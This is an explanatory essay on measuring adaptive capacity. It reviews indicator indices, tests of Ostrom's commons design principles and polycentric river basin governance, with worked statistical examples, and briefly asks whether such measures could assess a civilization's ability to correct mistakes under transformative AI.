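# Measuring the capacity to adapt: indicators from social-ecological research and whether they can show if a civilization can correct its mistakes under transformative AI

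## What adaptive capacity is and why it is hard to measure

Adaptive capacity is the ability of people and institutions to prepare for, respond to and learn from change. The term is used mostly in research on climate change and on the management of forests, fisheries and water, where it helps explain why one community keeps its livelihood through a drought and a similar one does not. Governments also use it. The Paris Agreement's Global Goal on Adaptation commits countries collectively to enhance adaptive capacity, and in 2025 they adopted the Belém Adaptation Indicators to go with the goal (Lamhauge and Duluk, *Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation (GGA)*, 2026). The indicators still lack guidance for their use, which negotiators have until November 2027 to work out, according to *Considerations for the Belem Addis Vision on Adaptation* (2026), a briefing from the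 US climate policy institute C2ES.

In a hypothetical village, farmers water their fields from wells that all draw on one aquifer, and a committee sets the pumping hours. The villagers, the committee and the aquifer form a *social-ecological system*, which means people, their institutions and the natural resource or environment they depend on, studied as one system. Adger (2006), in *Vulnerability*, explains that they are studied together because human action is so much a part of nature that any line between the two is arbitrary. In the village, the level of the water table determines which pumping rules make sense, and those rules in turn change the level.

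*Resilience* is the ability of such a system to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping its main functions. The village is resilient if it can lose a third of its water one summer and still be a farming village the next spring. *Adaptive capacity* is what the villagers have before that summer: some savings, a record of water levels, and a committee that can change the pumping hours without a two-year dispute. *Adaptation* is what they do with it, such as cutting the hours and planting a crop that needs less water. Giving up irrigated farming for another way of life would require *transformability*, the ability to create a fundamentally different system once the old one cannot continue. A visitor in a wet year can count the wells and read the committee's rules, but the capacity itself is latent, meaning that nobody can see it until something tests it.

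### Two research traditions

The ecological tradition goes back to *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), in which the ecologist Holling separated two properties that people often confuse. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster and more smoothly it returns. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships between populations. Psych Safety's later summary of the paper, also titled *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, retells its example of the spruce budworm, an insect that is very rare between outbreaks. The budworm forest is highly unstable, and Holling thought this instability made it enormously resilient. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he traced the two meanings to a tension between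 efficiency and persistence.

The Resilience Alliance, a research network, extended the idea to people and their institutions. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) split resilience into four components, which they illustrated with a landscape of basins. Latitude is how far the system can move before it can no longer recover. For the village, this is how far the water table can drop before farming does not come back. Precariousness is how close the system is to that limit, and resistance is how hard the system is to change. Panarchy covers influences from larger and smaller scales, such as a city that starts pumping from the same aquifer. They define adaptability as the capacity of the people in the system to influence its resilience.

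The climate vulnerability tradition starts from harm. Adger traces it to two older lines of work. Research on natural hazards studied why the same flood hurts some groups far more than others. Research following the economist Amartya Sen explained how famines can occur with no absolute shortage of food, when people lose the income or rights through which they obtain it. From this work came the idea that vulnerability depends on exposure (the kind and degree of stress a system experiences), sensitivity (how much the stress alters it) and adaptive capacity. Greater exposure or sensitivity raises vulnerability, while greater adaptive capacity lowers it.

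Adger thinks the two traditions agree on more than they dispute. This seems right about their concepts, but they differ in the data they collect. Vulnerability researchers ask who will be hurt, so they go door to door and record income, schooling and second jobs. Resilience researchers ask how the system reorganizes, so they want to know where its thresholds lie and whether the village committee and the regional water authority talk to each other. Vallury, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive capacity beyond the household*, mapped which works the studies in this field cite together and found a vulnerability cluster, a community resilience cluster and a small one in between. Resilience studies more often included what the review calls cross-level indicators, such as a county's participation in the national flood insurance program, while vulnerability studies more often added up individual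 scores. This is only a tendency, since one of the vulnerability studies, on communities after a tsunami, surveyed people about organization and cooperation.

### What researchers measure instead

Since capacity is latent, every indicator of it measures something else. Assets are the oldest substitute. Studies of this type count five kinds of capital (natural, physical, financial, social and human) on the theory that whoever has more can adapt more. Mortreux and Barnett, in *Adaptive capacity*, reviewed this literature and objected that the step from having to doing still lacked a proper test. The cases they collect are awkward for the theory. In northern Burkina Faso, Nielsen and Reenberg found the Rimaaibe, a traditionally disadvantaged group, adapting better than the wealthier Fulbe, whose values, among them a preference for living apart in the bush, held them back. Among Sri Lankan rice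 farmers, Truelove and colleagues compared a model built on assets and demography with one built on perceptions and beliefs. The second explained the farmers' intentions better, and the strongest single predictor was belief in the efficacy of adapting. (Intentions, admittedly, are not yet adaptation either.)

Other researchers look at institutional features, such as whether an agency monitors, whether it can revise its own rules, and who has authority. These features are closer to whatever turns resources into action, but institutions can be busy without adapting. Mortreux and Barnett cite a review of more than 300 examples of adaptation in the United Kingdom, over half of which were research activities. For Australia, they report a suspicion that research dominates because it lets governments put off hard decisions. A checklist that gives points for plans and studies would give both countries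 high scores.

A third approach estimates capacity from the structure of the system, such as the variety of its livelihoods or the number of its backups. One of Mortreux and Barnett's cases supports this approach. In a South Indian fishery, the most vulnerable households were wealthier ones that lived from fishing alone, which a count of assets would have missed. But structure only shows which options exist, not whether people will use them. Counting backups can also overstate capacity, since two wells in the same aquifer could run dry together.

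The remaining option is to assess past performance, which has the advantage of being about real events. Engle (2011), in *Adaptive capacity and its assessment*, proposed studying the governance and management that had helped people through recent climatic events. *Adaptation of Small Scale Fisheries to Environmental Change*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies, did something similar for fishing communities, because most earlier work in that field had examined latent capacity instead of observed responses. It found no universal set of factors behind the responses. The choice of event also matters. Mortreux and Barnett describe a "normalization bias" in which people who have coped with a minor cyclone conclude that they can cope with any cyclone and disregard the next warning. A researcher who scores a village on how it handled its last mild drought could likewise overestimate its ability to handle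 a severe one.

### How a composite index is built

Most large assessments combine several substitutes into a composite index, a single score. The builders first *normalize* the indicators, so that dollars and percentages share one scale. A common method gives the lowest place in the sample a 0 and the highest a 1:

normalized value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Then they *weight* the indicators by importance and *aggregate* them, usually by adding up the weighted values. Here are three invented villages with two indicators each:

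| Village | Savings per household | Wells with a meter | Savings, normalized | Meters, normalized | Score, equal weights | Score, savings at 75% | Score, meters at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | $600 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| C | $100 | 90% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each village ranks first under one of the weightings, even though the data are the same. Normalization can also change the ranking. If a fourth village with savings of $1,700 and meters on 30% of its wells joins the sample, then under equal weights A's score drops to 0.25 and B's to 0.41, while C's stays at 0.50. C now ranks above B, although neither village has changed.

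Vallury and colleagues found that some studies asked experts to weight the indicators, some weighted them all equally, and some used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of indicators along which places differ most. Places may differ most on something that has little to do with adapting. Mortreux and Barnett report that national and regional indices typically use equal weights, and they relay the standard complaints that the weighting in such indices is subjective and the variables overlap.

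Combining scores also requires an assumption about whether one strength can make up for the lack of another. Adding them lets savings make up for missing meters, while multiplying them would give both A and C a zero. Siders (2018), in *Adaptive capacity to climate change*, a Stanford dissertation, sorted 158 proposed determinants of capacity into eight functions and argued that all eight are critical, though a community can achieve each in several ways. If this is correct, a plain sum is misleading because it can be high for a place that lacks one function altogether.

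### What would make an index valid

Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, three of which matter for these indices. *Content validity* is how fully the indicators cover the concept. The village score has little of it because it ignores whether the committee can change its rules. *Construct validity* is how well an indicator measures the concept it is meant to measure. If the score ranked a hundred villages in nearly the same order as their average income, it would probably be measuring wealth instead. *Criterion validity* is how closely an indicator agrees with an independently observed outcome, such as losses or recovery. Testing this in the villages requires a drought. If C, which has meters but empty savings accounts, then loses the smallest share of its harvest, an index that ranked A highest has failed, even if its indicators looked sensible.

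Criterion validity is the hardest of the three to establish. The drought has to come and hit the villages about equally, or the researcher will mistake luck for capacity. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. In *Operationalizing and measuring climate change adaptation success*, Bartelet, Barnes and colleagues (2025) say it is still unclear how to test the existing definitions empirically. They take one of them, lower risk and vulnerability without harming sustainability, as a first candidate.

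The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines adaptive capacity as the potential to respond *successfully* and calls it a necessary condition for effective adaptation. By that definition, anyone who adapted well must have had the capacity, so the Rimaaibe must have had it all along. No evidence could then disprove the claim that effective adaptation requires capacity, and the claim predicts nothing. Researchers can test it only if they score capacity before the event.

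### What the reviews found

In 2011 Engle called adaptive capacity a relatively under-researched topic, but research soon increased. Mortreux and Barnett counted 59 articles on adaptive capacity and climate in the first eleven months of 2016, up from 10 in 2009. But much of the research did not build on earlier work. Siders (2019), in *Adaptive capacity to climate change*, reviewed 276 studies and found that 46% cited no earlier work on adaptive capacity, even work on similar topics in the same region. The studies contained more than 64 indices or frameworks and 37 proxy measures of outcomes. Advanced Science News' *Adapting to Climate Change Together* (2019), a summary of the review, adds that only one of the frameworks appeared in more than one paper. Definitions also vary. Espinoza Córdova, Krause and colleagues, in *Framing adaptive capacity of coastal communities*, examined 42 indicator-based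 assessments of coasts and found that the 28 that defined adaptive capacity all did so differently.

Reuse matters for validity because a measure improves when a second team applies it elsewhere and reports where it failed. Only one framework in 64 was ever used again, so hardly anyone could find out where the frameworks fail.

Vallury and colleagues examined what researchers measure when they study groups larger than a household. From 3,070 search results they kept 287 empirical studies, all nominally about communities, regions, nations or similar groups. The majority simply aggregated data on individuals or households. In the village, this would mean averaging the savings of forty families without asking about the committee. Very few studies included anything about relations between levels, such as joint monitoring or the distribution of authority, partly because collecting such data takes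 long interviews and surveys. *Studies on adaptive capacity to climate change*, by Chapagain, Banskota and colleagues, cites Siders's count that household and community studies each made up 20% of the literature and national studies 3%. Household measures are more dominant than those shares suggest, because many "community" figures are aggregated household data.

Most of the 287 studies also measured capacity at a single point in time, and none compared cases where people successfully used their capacity with cases where it went unused even though they needed to adapt. I think the lack of this comparison is the most serious gap, because it is the one that could show whether the indicators track anything that matters in a crisis. *Potential activities in the area of adaptive capacity assessment*, a note that the UN climate change secretariat (UNFCCC) prepared in April 2026, still lists the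 difficulty of linking capacity to observed outcomes among the problems of existing approaches.

### From villages to a civilization

*Civilizational correctability* is a civilization's ability to notice that it has made a serious mistake and to reverse or repair it. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Correctability looks like adaptive capacity at the largest possible level, but it is even harder to measure. The normalization formula divides by the difference between the maximum and minimum scores, which is zero when the sample is a single civilization. Researchers have spent decades trying to measure whether fisheries, river basins, agencies and nations can learn and reorganize, and some of those places have since had a drought or hurricane. Did any of the indicators match what happened? If one did, could it also show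 whether a civilization can still notice and correct its mistakes while AI transforms it?

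## Irrigation, forest and fishing commons: testing Ostrom's design principles

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have shared the water of the Turia River for at least 550 years, and probably for close to a thousand. In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied them together with Swiss alpine pastures and Japanese village forests to learn how people can use a common-pool resource for centuries without ruining it. A resource is *common-pool* if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for others. An irrigation canal is an example, since a farmer can open his gate out of turn and the water he takes never reaches the farms below.

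In most years the water in Valencia runs low for part of the season, and farmers along each canal then take turns in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, farmers water only the crops that need it most. If the drought goes on, the *syndic*, the elected head of the canal, increasingly decides how long each farmer may have water.

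Cheating is difficult because so many people are watching. The farmer next in line works near the canal, where he can see what the man ahead of him is doing. Ditch-riders patrol the canal, the syndic supervises the ditch-riders, and the farmers elect the syndic, who must farm land on the canal himself. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide at once, in front of onlookers. The syndic whose canal is involved does not judge the case.

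For the penalties, Ostrom turned to nearby Castellón, which had a similar system and books of fines surviving from the fifteenth century. Guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. She estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. About 200 thefts were recorded out of those 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%. The regulations allowed high fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. Ostrom thought that harshly punishing someone who usually obeys but cheats once in desperation would mostly create resentment. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, based on trials of farmers in the Spanish city of Mula, offers another explanation, that tolerating some thefts can make the community better off.

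### The eight principles

As Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009), in *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, recount, Ostrom first tried hard to find specific rules that worked everywhere, and failed. The Spanish systems alone differed a good deal. Farmers in Murcia had fixed time slots instead of Valencia's open-ended turns, and farmers in Alicante bought and sold their minutes of water at auction. She therefore moved up a level and proposed eight general design principles that long-lived commons seemed to share:

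1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders can take the benefit of work that the users put in.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users get is in proportion to the labor, material or money they contribute. People are readier to obey rules that make sense in their own fields and seem fair.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. They know the local conditions first-hand and can tell when a rule no longer suits them.
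4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them. This makes violations visible and gives the monitors a reason to do the job well.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offense, so they deter habitual cheats without driving away someone who slipped once.
6. Users have a quick and cheap local way to settle disputes, before a quarrel over one gate ends cooperation along the whole canal.
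7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Rules from outside may not fit the place.
8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones, which deal with problems that no group can solve alone. Valencia's seven syndics, for instance, decide together when the low-water rules begin.

Ostrom's principles work largely through trust. A farmer will usually keep his irrigation gate shut if he trusts the others to do the same, but will be tempted to open it if he doesn't. Most of the principles give him reason to trust them, either by showing him what they do or by assuring him that the arrangement is fair.

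Historians dispute whether Valencia meets the third principle. Garrido (2011) says that Ostrom relied on works that described the Spanish systems as democratic or held that irrigators could change the rules, and that most Spanish experts disagree with those views. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *El ejercicio de la autonomía local en las acequias de la Huerta*, describes the canals' governing body as an elected oligarchic board. If this is right, one of the best-known successes in the literature lasted for centuries without much participation by ordinary farmers.

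### What the 2010 review found

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book that evaluated her design principles, whether or not they mentioned them by name. They rated how strongly each study supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine studies that argued mainly from theory, without presenting new cases, averaged 2.33, while the detailed case studies averaged 3.85.

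The reviewers took 77 cases from the detailed studies. They divided principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each, giving eleven conditions to test. For every case they recorded whether the community had succeeded or failed and whether each condition was present, leaving a blank where the original author was silent or unclear. Fisher's exact test gives the probability (P) of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the condition had nothing to do with success. Phi measures the strength of the association, like a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, with 0 meaning no association and 1 a perfect one.

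| Condition | Successes with / without it | Failures with / without it | Cases | P | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 / 2 | 8 / 22 | 63 | < 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 42 | 0.049 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.63 (published: 0.74) |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 22 | 0.002 | 0.82 (published: 0.63) |
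| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 / 6 | 7 / 16 | 49 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 | 63 | < 0.0001 | 0.59 |
| 4B. Monitors are accountable to users | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 | 38 | < 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 | 36 | 0.019 | 0.40 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | 26 / 2 | 8 / 6 | 42 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 7. Right to organize | 28 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 51 | 0.032 | 0.31 |
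| 8. Nested organization | 27 / 4 | 13 / 7 | 51 | 0.065 | 0.26 |

To compute phi, let *a* and *b* be the successes with and without the condition, and *c* and *d* the failures with and without it:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For monitors who are accountable to users, this is (27 × 8 − 2 × 1) / √(29 × 9 × 28 × 10), or 214 / 270.3, which is 0.79. For nested organization it is (27 × 7 − 4 × 13) / √(31 × 20 × 40 × 11), or 137 / 522.3, which is 0.26. Both conditions were common among successes, but only 1 of 9 failures had accountable monitors, while 13 of 20 had nested organization. A researcher who looked only at successful commons would have thought the two conditions about equally important.

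The published phi values for 2A and 2B do not match the published counts. If the counts are correct, proportional benefits had the strongest association of any principle, although this is based on only 22 cases.

Every condition was more common among successes than among failures, and ten of the eleven passed the usual 5% threshold. But with eleven tests, it is more likely that one passes by luck. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by eleven, which lowers it to about 0.45%. Six conditions still pass: boundaries around users, both parts of principle 2, participation, and both parts of monitoring. The evidence for the other five is much weaker than the reviewers suggest when they call the principles as a whole "well supported".

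### Can the principles explain success?

Nobody observed the outcomes in the table independently, which weakens it as a test of criterion validity. The same author usually described both a community's rules and how well it was doing, and the reviewers followed the author's statements even where their own impression differed. An author who knows Ostrom's work may look harder for boundaries and monitors in a thriving forest than in a ruined one. There is some evidence against such a bias, since the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more (3.97 on average) than the 60 that did (3.60), and the difference was not statistically significant.

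Coding a case also takes judgment, and Cox and colleagues did not have a second person code every one. They explained that many of the case studies had already gone through the principles one by one, which left less to interpret. Missing data is a bigger problem. No condition has data for more than 63 of the 77 cases, and the accountability of monitors has data for 38, only nine of them failures. If the reviewers had misread two of those failures and the monitors there were in fact accountable, phi would drop from 0.79 to 0.62. Because of the missing data, each phi also comes from a different set of communities, so small differences between the phi values mean little.

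The 77 cases are also not a random sample of commons. Systems that last for centuries leave records, such as books of fines, and attract historians, so they are more likely to be studied than systems that collapse within a few years and may leave no record at all. The review includes many failures, but probably the better documented ones. If the short-lived commons it missed often had clear boundaries and good monitors too, the table would overstate how much these features help.

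An accurate association can still mislead about cause. The statistical studies of monitoring that Cox and colleagues cite disagree. In the Kumaon Himalaya of India, Agrawal and Yadama found that forests were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months. Agrawal and Chhatre later examined 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards because their forest was in bad condition. If so, a guard would look like a sign of failure in a single survey, even though we would hope that a village with adaptive capacity would notice the damage and hire someone to stop it. Finding out whether the guard helped would require a record of the forest's condition before and after the hiring.

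A commons can also violate several principles at once, which makes it hard to know which one mattered. Gautam and Shivakoti compared two forests in the hills of Nepal. In Jylachitti, households paid and supervised two guards themselves. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and users had no say over their work. Overextraction was becoming a problem in Dhulikhel, which fits the idea that monitors should answer to users. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting there, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so the overextraction could also reflect rules that did not fit local custom.

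Critics mainly complain that the principles describe formal rules and miss what makes people follow them. Cleaver studied water management in Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, where people preferred spending time on reaching a consensus to setting up penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best also stood out for its other cooperation and its cheerful social occasions. On this view, strong relationships produce both good water management and any rules that accompany it, so copying the rules elsewhere would achieve little. Cleaver also warned that powerful people can make the decisions even where there is formal participation. Cox and colleagues agree that the principles are incomplete and that markets, group size and differences within a group also matter. As they argue, these omissions don't undermine the associations between the principles and successful management, but associations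 are not enough for anyone who wants to use the principles to build a new institution.

Araral criticized the review in *Ostrom, Hardin and the Commons* (2014). Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold replied in *Design principles in commons science* (2016) that he had made factual errors, but they conceded that the relationships among the variables were difficult to disentangle and that their analysis had lumped different outcomes together. They considered both to be problems for commons research in general. Their definition of success illustrates the second problem. They coded a case as a success if its author reported good long-term *environmental* management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear failure in *collective action* and management. A village whose members cooperate while the fish disappear fits neither definition well.

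### Combinations of principles

If the principles work together, testing them one at a time may be the wrong approach. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) had teams of three recode 69 of the 77 cases, all of them about irrigation, fishing or forests. They also defined success more strictly, requiring a commons to be free of conflict and distrust as well as ecological decline. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes met an average of 8.7 of the eleven conditions, compared with 4.3 for the failures.

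A count does not show which conditions depend on each other, so the team used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each case as a combination of yes-or-no conditions and searches for the combinations that go with success. No condition was both necessary (success never occurs without it) and sufficient (it produces success by itself). Four combinations led to success, and each included most of the eleven conditions. Across all three resources, the two parts of principle 2 (rules that fit the place and benefits in proportion to contributions) distinguished successes from failures most clearly.

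The type of resource mattered too. Knowing who belongs to the group seemed more important for fish that move around, and monitoring more important for forests and irrigation water. This is plausible, since forests are easier to guard than moving fish. However, 13 of the 20 fishery cases had no information on whether monitors were accountable, so accountable monitors may seem less important in fisheries partly because of missing data.

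Missing data limited the analysis, since only 27 of the 69 cases had information on all eleven conditions. The team repeated the analysis twice for the full set, once treating every blank as absent and once as present, and the particular combinations of conditions became less reliable. The recoding also disagreed with the 2010 coding often enough that the team called for better guidelines. The stricter definition of success is also a problem because its coding procedure includes collective choice and equity among users. These are close to principles 3 and 2, so part of the association may come from measuring the same thing twice.

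The general result is still believable, and it is another reason to distrust a plain sum of scores. If monitors help only where the rules make sense to the people they watch, a community with excellent monitoring and absurd rules should get little credit for the monitoring. The failed cases met more than four of the conditions on average, so meeting some of them is a poor sign of success.

Later research covers places where people disagree about who should govern. *Actor Resistance Influences Effectiveness of Ostrom’s Design Principles for Governing Contested Landscapes*, published in April 2024, links the principles' effectiveness to resistance from the people involved. This addresses a weakness Cleaver had pointed out, that a list of rules does not show who has the power to ignore them.

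### Endurance and the ability to adapt

*Ostrom Design Principles*, from the Ostrom Workshop, a research center at Indiana University, judges an institution's success by whether it makes the resource more likely to last and whether the institution itself persists across generations because people follow its rules. Neither criterion is the same as adaptive capacity, because an institution can last either by adapting well or because it has not yet faced anything its old rules could not handle.

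Institutions can last without managing their resources well. In *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles*, Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017) reviewed 54 papers from five continents and needed a category for institutions that had lasted but performed poorly. They also concluded that the principles cannot reliably diagnose young institutions (those up to 15 years old), because a fragile one may still develop the features it lacks. This limits the principles' use as an early warning, since they are most informative about institutions that have already lasted or failed.

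Valencia's farmers adapted to drought by keeping a second set of rules ready and switching to it when the river ran low. But drought was a familiar problem, and they had centuries to work out a response. Since 1951 a large dam upstream has also evened out the flow, and they have needed the emergency rules less often. The system's survival since then is therefore weaker evidence for its rules than its survival before the dam.

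A feature that helps a commons last may also make it slower to change. Rising wages in Switzerland made shared pastures more expensive to maintain, and villages had to reorganize the work. Ostrom noted that villages which required unanimous consent to change their institutions adjusted more slowly than those with less inclusive rules. A checklist that gave more points for more participation would wrongly rank the slower villages higher. Giving points for clear boundaries, Ostrom's first principle, can cause a similar error. Some herding groups in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so they would lose points for the flexibility that critics of the principle think such systems need.

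The principles include two parts of adaptation, monitoring the resource and being able to revise the rules. Cox and colleagues' proposed revision of the list separated monitoring the resource from monitoring its users, since noticing that the fish are getting smaller and catching rule-breakers are different tasks. They cite a comparison of four US oyster fisheries in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. Their table cannot show whether this holds more widely, because the coding for condition 4A combined both kinds of monitoring. The table also recorded only whether users *could* change the rules, not whether they did so after bad news or how long it took them.

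Some of the data for a better test may already exist. When a study described the same community before and after important changes, the reviewers could enter it as two cases. Often these were commons that had done well in the past but were now struggling with something new, such as a timber market. The 2010 analysis counted each such pair as one success and one failure. Comparing the two entries could show which principles a community had before the change, and whether communities with more of them coped better.

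## River basins: does polycentric governance improve adaptation?

A large river usually has many authorities, each in charge of a stretch or a task, unlike a canal near Valencia, which has one syndic. Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, for example, covers four states and a federal territory. Nested organization, Ostrom's principle for larger systems like this, had the weakest association with success in Cox and colleagues' review. Water researchers have tested a broader idea called *polycentric governance*, in which several partly independent decision centres govern under shared rules and take account of one another.

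A hypothetical river flows past a farming district, then a city, then a port. Each place has its own water authority, which sets local rules and spends its own money. A national law requires the three authorities to share their flow measurements and bring disputes to a joint council. When the farmers want to pump more in a dry summer, the city learns of it in time to object, and the farmers may settle for less. Without the council and the shared measurements, the three authorities would still exist, but the city would find out about the pumping when its intake pipes ran dry. This is *fragmentation*, many centres without coordination. Under *centralization*, a ministry in the capital would decide how much everyone pumps.

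The polycentric river and the fragmented one each have three authorities, so counting authorities doesn't distinguish them. Counting contacts between authorities doesn't settle the matter either. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, note that fragmented systems can have dense networks too. Fragmented systems lack mutual adjustment, where one authority changes its plans because of what another is doing.

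The idea of polycentric governance comes from research on cities. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the term in 1961 for metropolitan areas with many overlapping local governments. Critics thought such areas were chaotic, but the three replied that whether the governments worked together as a system was "an empirical question in particular cases". In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and other US cities, and found no large centralized department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few agencies ran radio communication and crime laboratories, so the best number of agencies depended on the task.

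### Claimed benefits and their costs

Supporters expect several centres to adapt better partly because they can run experiments in parallel. The city on the imaginary river might repair leaking pipes while the farming district pays for better sprinklers. If the sprinklers don't work well, only one district has wasted its money, and if they do, others can copy them. But this arrangement duplicates effort, since each authority needs its own engineers and may repeat a trial that failed upstream.

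Local authorities also know local conditions, so they can write rules that fit. But they may ignore harm to others. Morrison and colleagues give the example of neighboring communities that plan loosely in risk-prone areas to attract investors, with environmental effects that spill over into the next region.

A third argument for polycentric governance is that one authority can back up another. If the port's flood warnings fail, the city's may still reach people. But when two authorities share a duty, each can blame the other after a flood, and voters may not know whom to punish. Some scholars also think redundancy makes a system less nimble.

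Finally, independent centres can correct each other's mistakes. The city's engineers can challenge the farmers' measurements in front of the council, whereas a ministry that misreads its own gauges may have nobody to contradict it. But authorities with a right to object can easily gain the power to block decisions, and each additional veto makes agreement slower and more expensive. Whether several centres help a basin adapt therefore depends on how often they correct each other and how often they merely obstruct each other.

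### Scoring river basins

The best-known comparison uses data from Twin2Go, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2011. According to Twin2Go's *Final Publishable Summary Report* (2011), more than a hundred experts supplied information on 29 cases in Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia between March and June 2010. They answered most questions by choosing a predefined score, and the project team later checked the chosen scores for consistency. The questionnaire covered how authorities shared power and coordinated, contextual factors such as corruption, and performance, including responses to climate change. Where a river crossed a border, each case covered only one country's part of it.

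Pahl-Wostl and colleagues analyzed all 29 cases in *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* (2012). They reported that regimes with both distributed power and effective coordination performed better in diverse contexts, and that the ability to respond to climate change was strongly related to polycentric governance. In 2014, Pahl-Wostl and Knieper studied 27 national river basins with a method that can analyze combinations of conditions.

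The polycentricity score had three parts. Distribution of power covered how authorities divided their functions, how centralized the system was (which counted double), and technical capacity and economies of scale. Vertical coordination covered cooperation between levels of government and the involvement of local governments. Horizontal coordination covered cooperation between authorities at the same level and the integration of water laws.

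In a follow-up, *A Comparative Analysis of Water Governance, Water Management, and Environmental Performance*, Knieper and Pahl-Wostl (2016) combined the three parts by averaging their mean and their minimum. A basin with 0.9 for distribution of power, 0.8 for vertical coordination and 0.1 for horizontal coordination has a mean of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.1, so it scores 0.35, whereas the mean alone would have put it above the halfway mark. Under this formula, having more authorities can't make up for poor coordination between them.

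### How the fuzzy-set method works

Baggio and colleagues had to decide whether or not each commons met a condition. *Fuzzy-set* qualitative comparative analysis allows partial membership, so a basin can have a score of 0.7 in the set of polycentric basins, where 0 means fully outside and 1 fully inside. The researchers then round these scores to sort the basins into combinations of conditions, and test whether each combination goes with the outcome. If rich and poor polycentric basins both do well, they drop income from the formula.

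The test relies on two numbers. *Consistency* measures how reliably the outcome accompanies the condition, and *coverage* measures how much of the outcome the condition accounts for. Here are five invented basins:

| Basin | Polycentric | Adapts well | Overlap (the smaller value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
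| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

consistency = total overlap / total of the condition = 2.1 / 2.5 = 0.84

coverage = total overlap / total of the outcome = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75

Basin R lowers the consistency most, because it is fairly polycentric but adapts badly. Basin S lowers the coverage most, because it adapts fairly well without being polycentric. Researchers commonly require a consistency of at least 0.8 before they call a condition *sufficient*, so polycentricity would count as sufficient here.

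Low values can fool this test. A basin with 0.2 for polycentricity and 0.4 for adapting well has 0.6 for *not* adapting well. Since 0.2 is below both numbers, the basin counts as support for opposite conclusions. A stricter measure, PRI consistency, subtracts this ambiguous overlap:

PRI consistency = (total overlap − ambiguous overlap) / (total of the condition − ambiguous overlap)

For each basin, the ambiguous overlap is the smallest of its values for "polycentric", "adapts well" and "does not adapt well". The overlaps in the table add up to 0.9, which gives (2.1 − 0.9) / (2.5 − 0.9), or 0.75. Pahl-Wostl and Knieper required at least 0.7.

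### Which basins did well

The 2014 study found that basins that combined dispersed authority with effective coordination were better able to manage climate-related challenges. This finding does not explain why basins fail, because the method analyzes high and low performance separately, and basins without this combination may succeed in another way. For evidence on failure, Baldwin and colleagues cite a study by da Silveira and Richards, in which dispersed authority was not adaptive when mechanisms for coordination and information exchange were missing.

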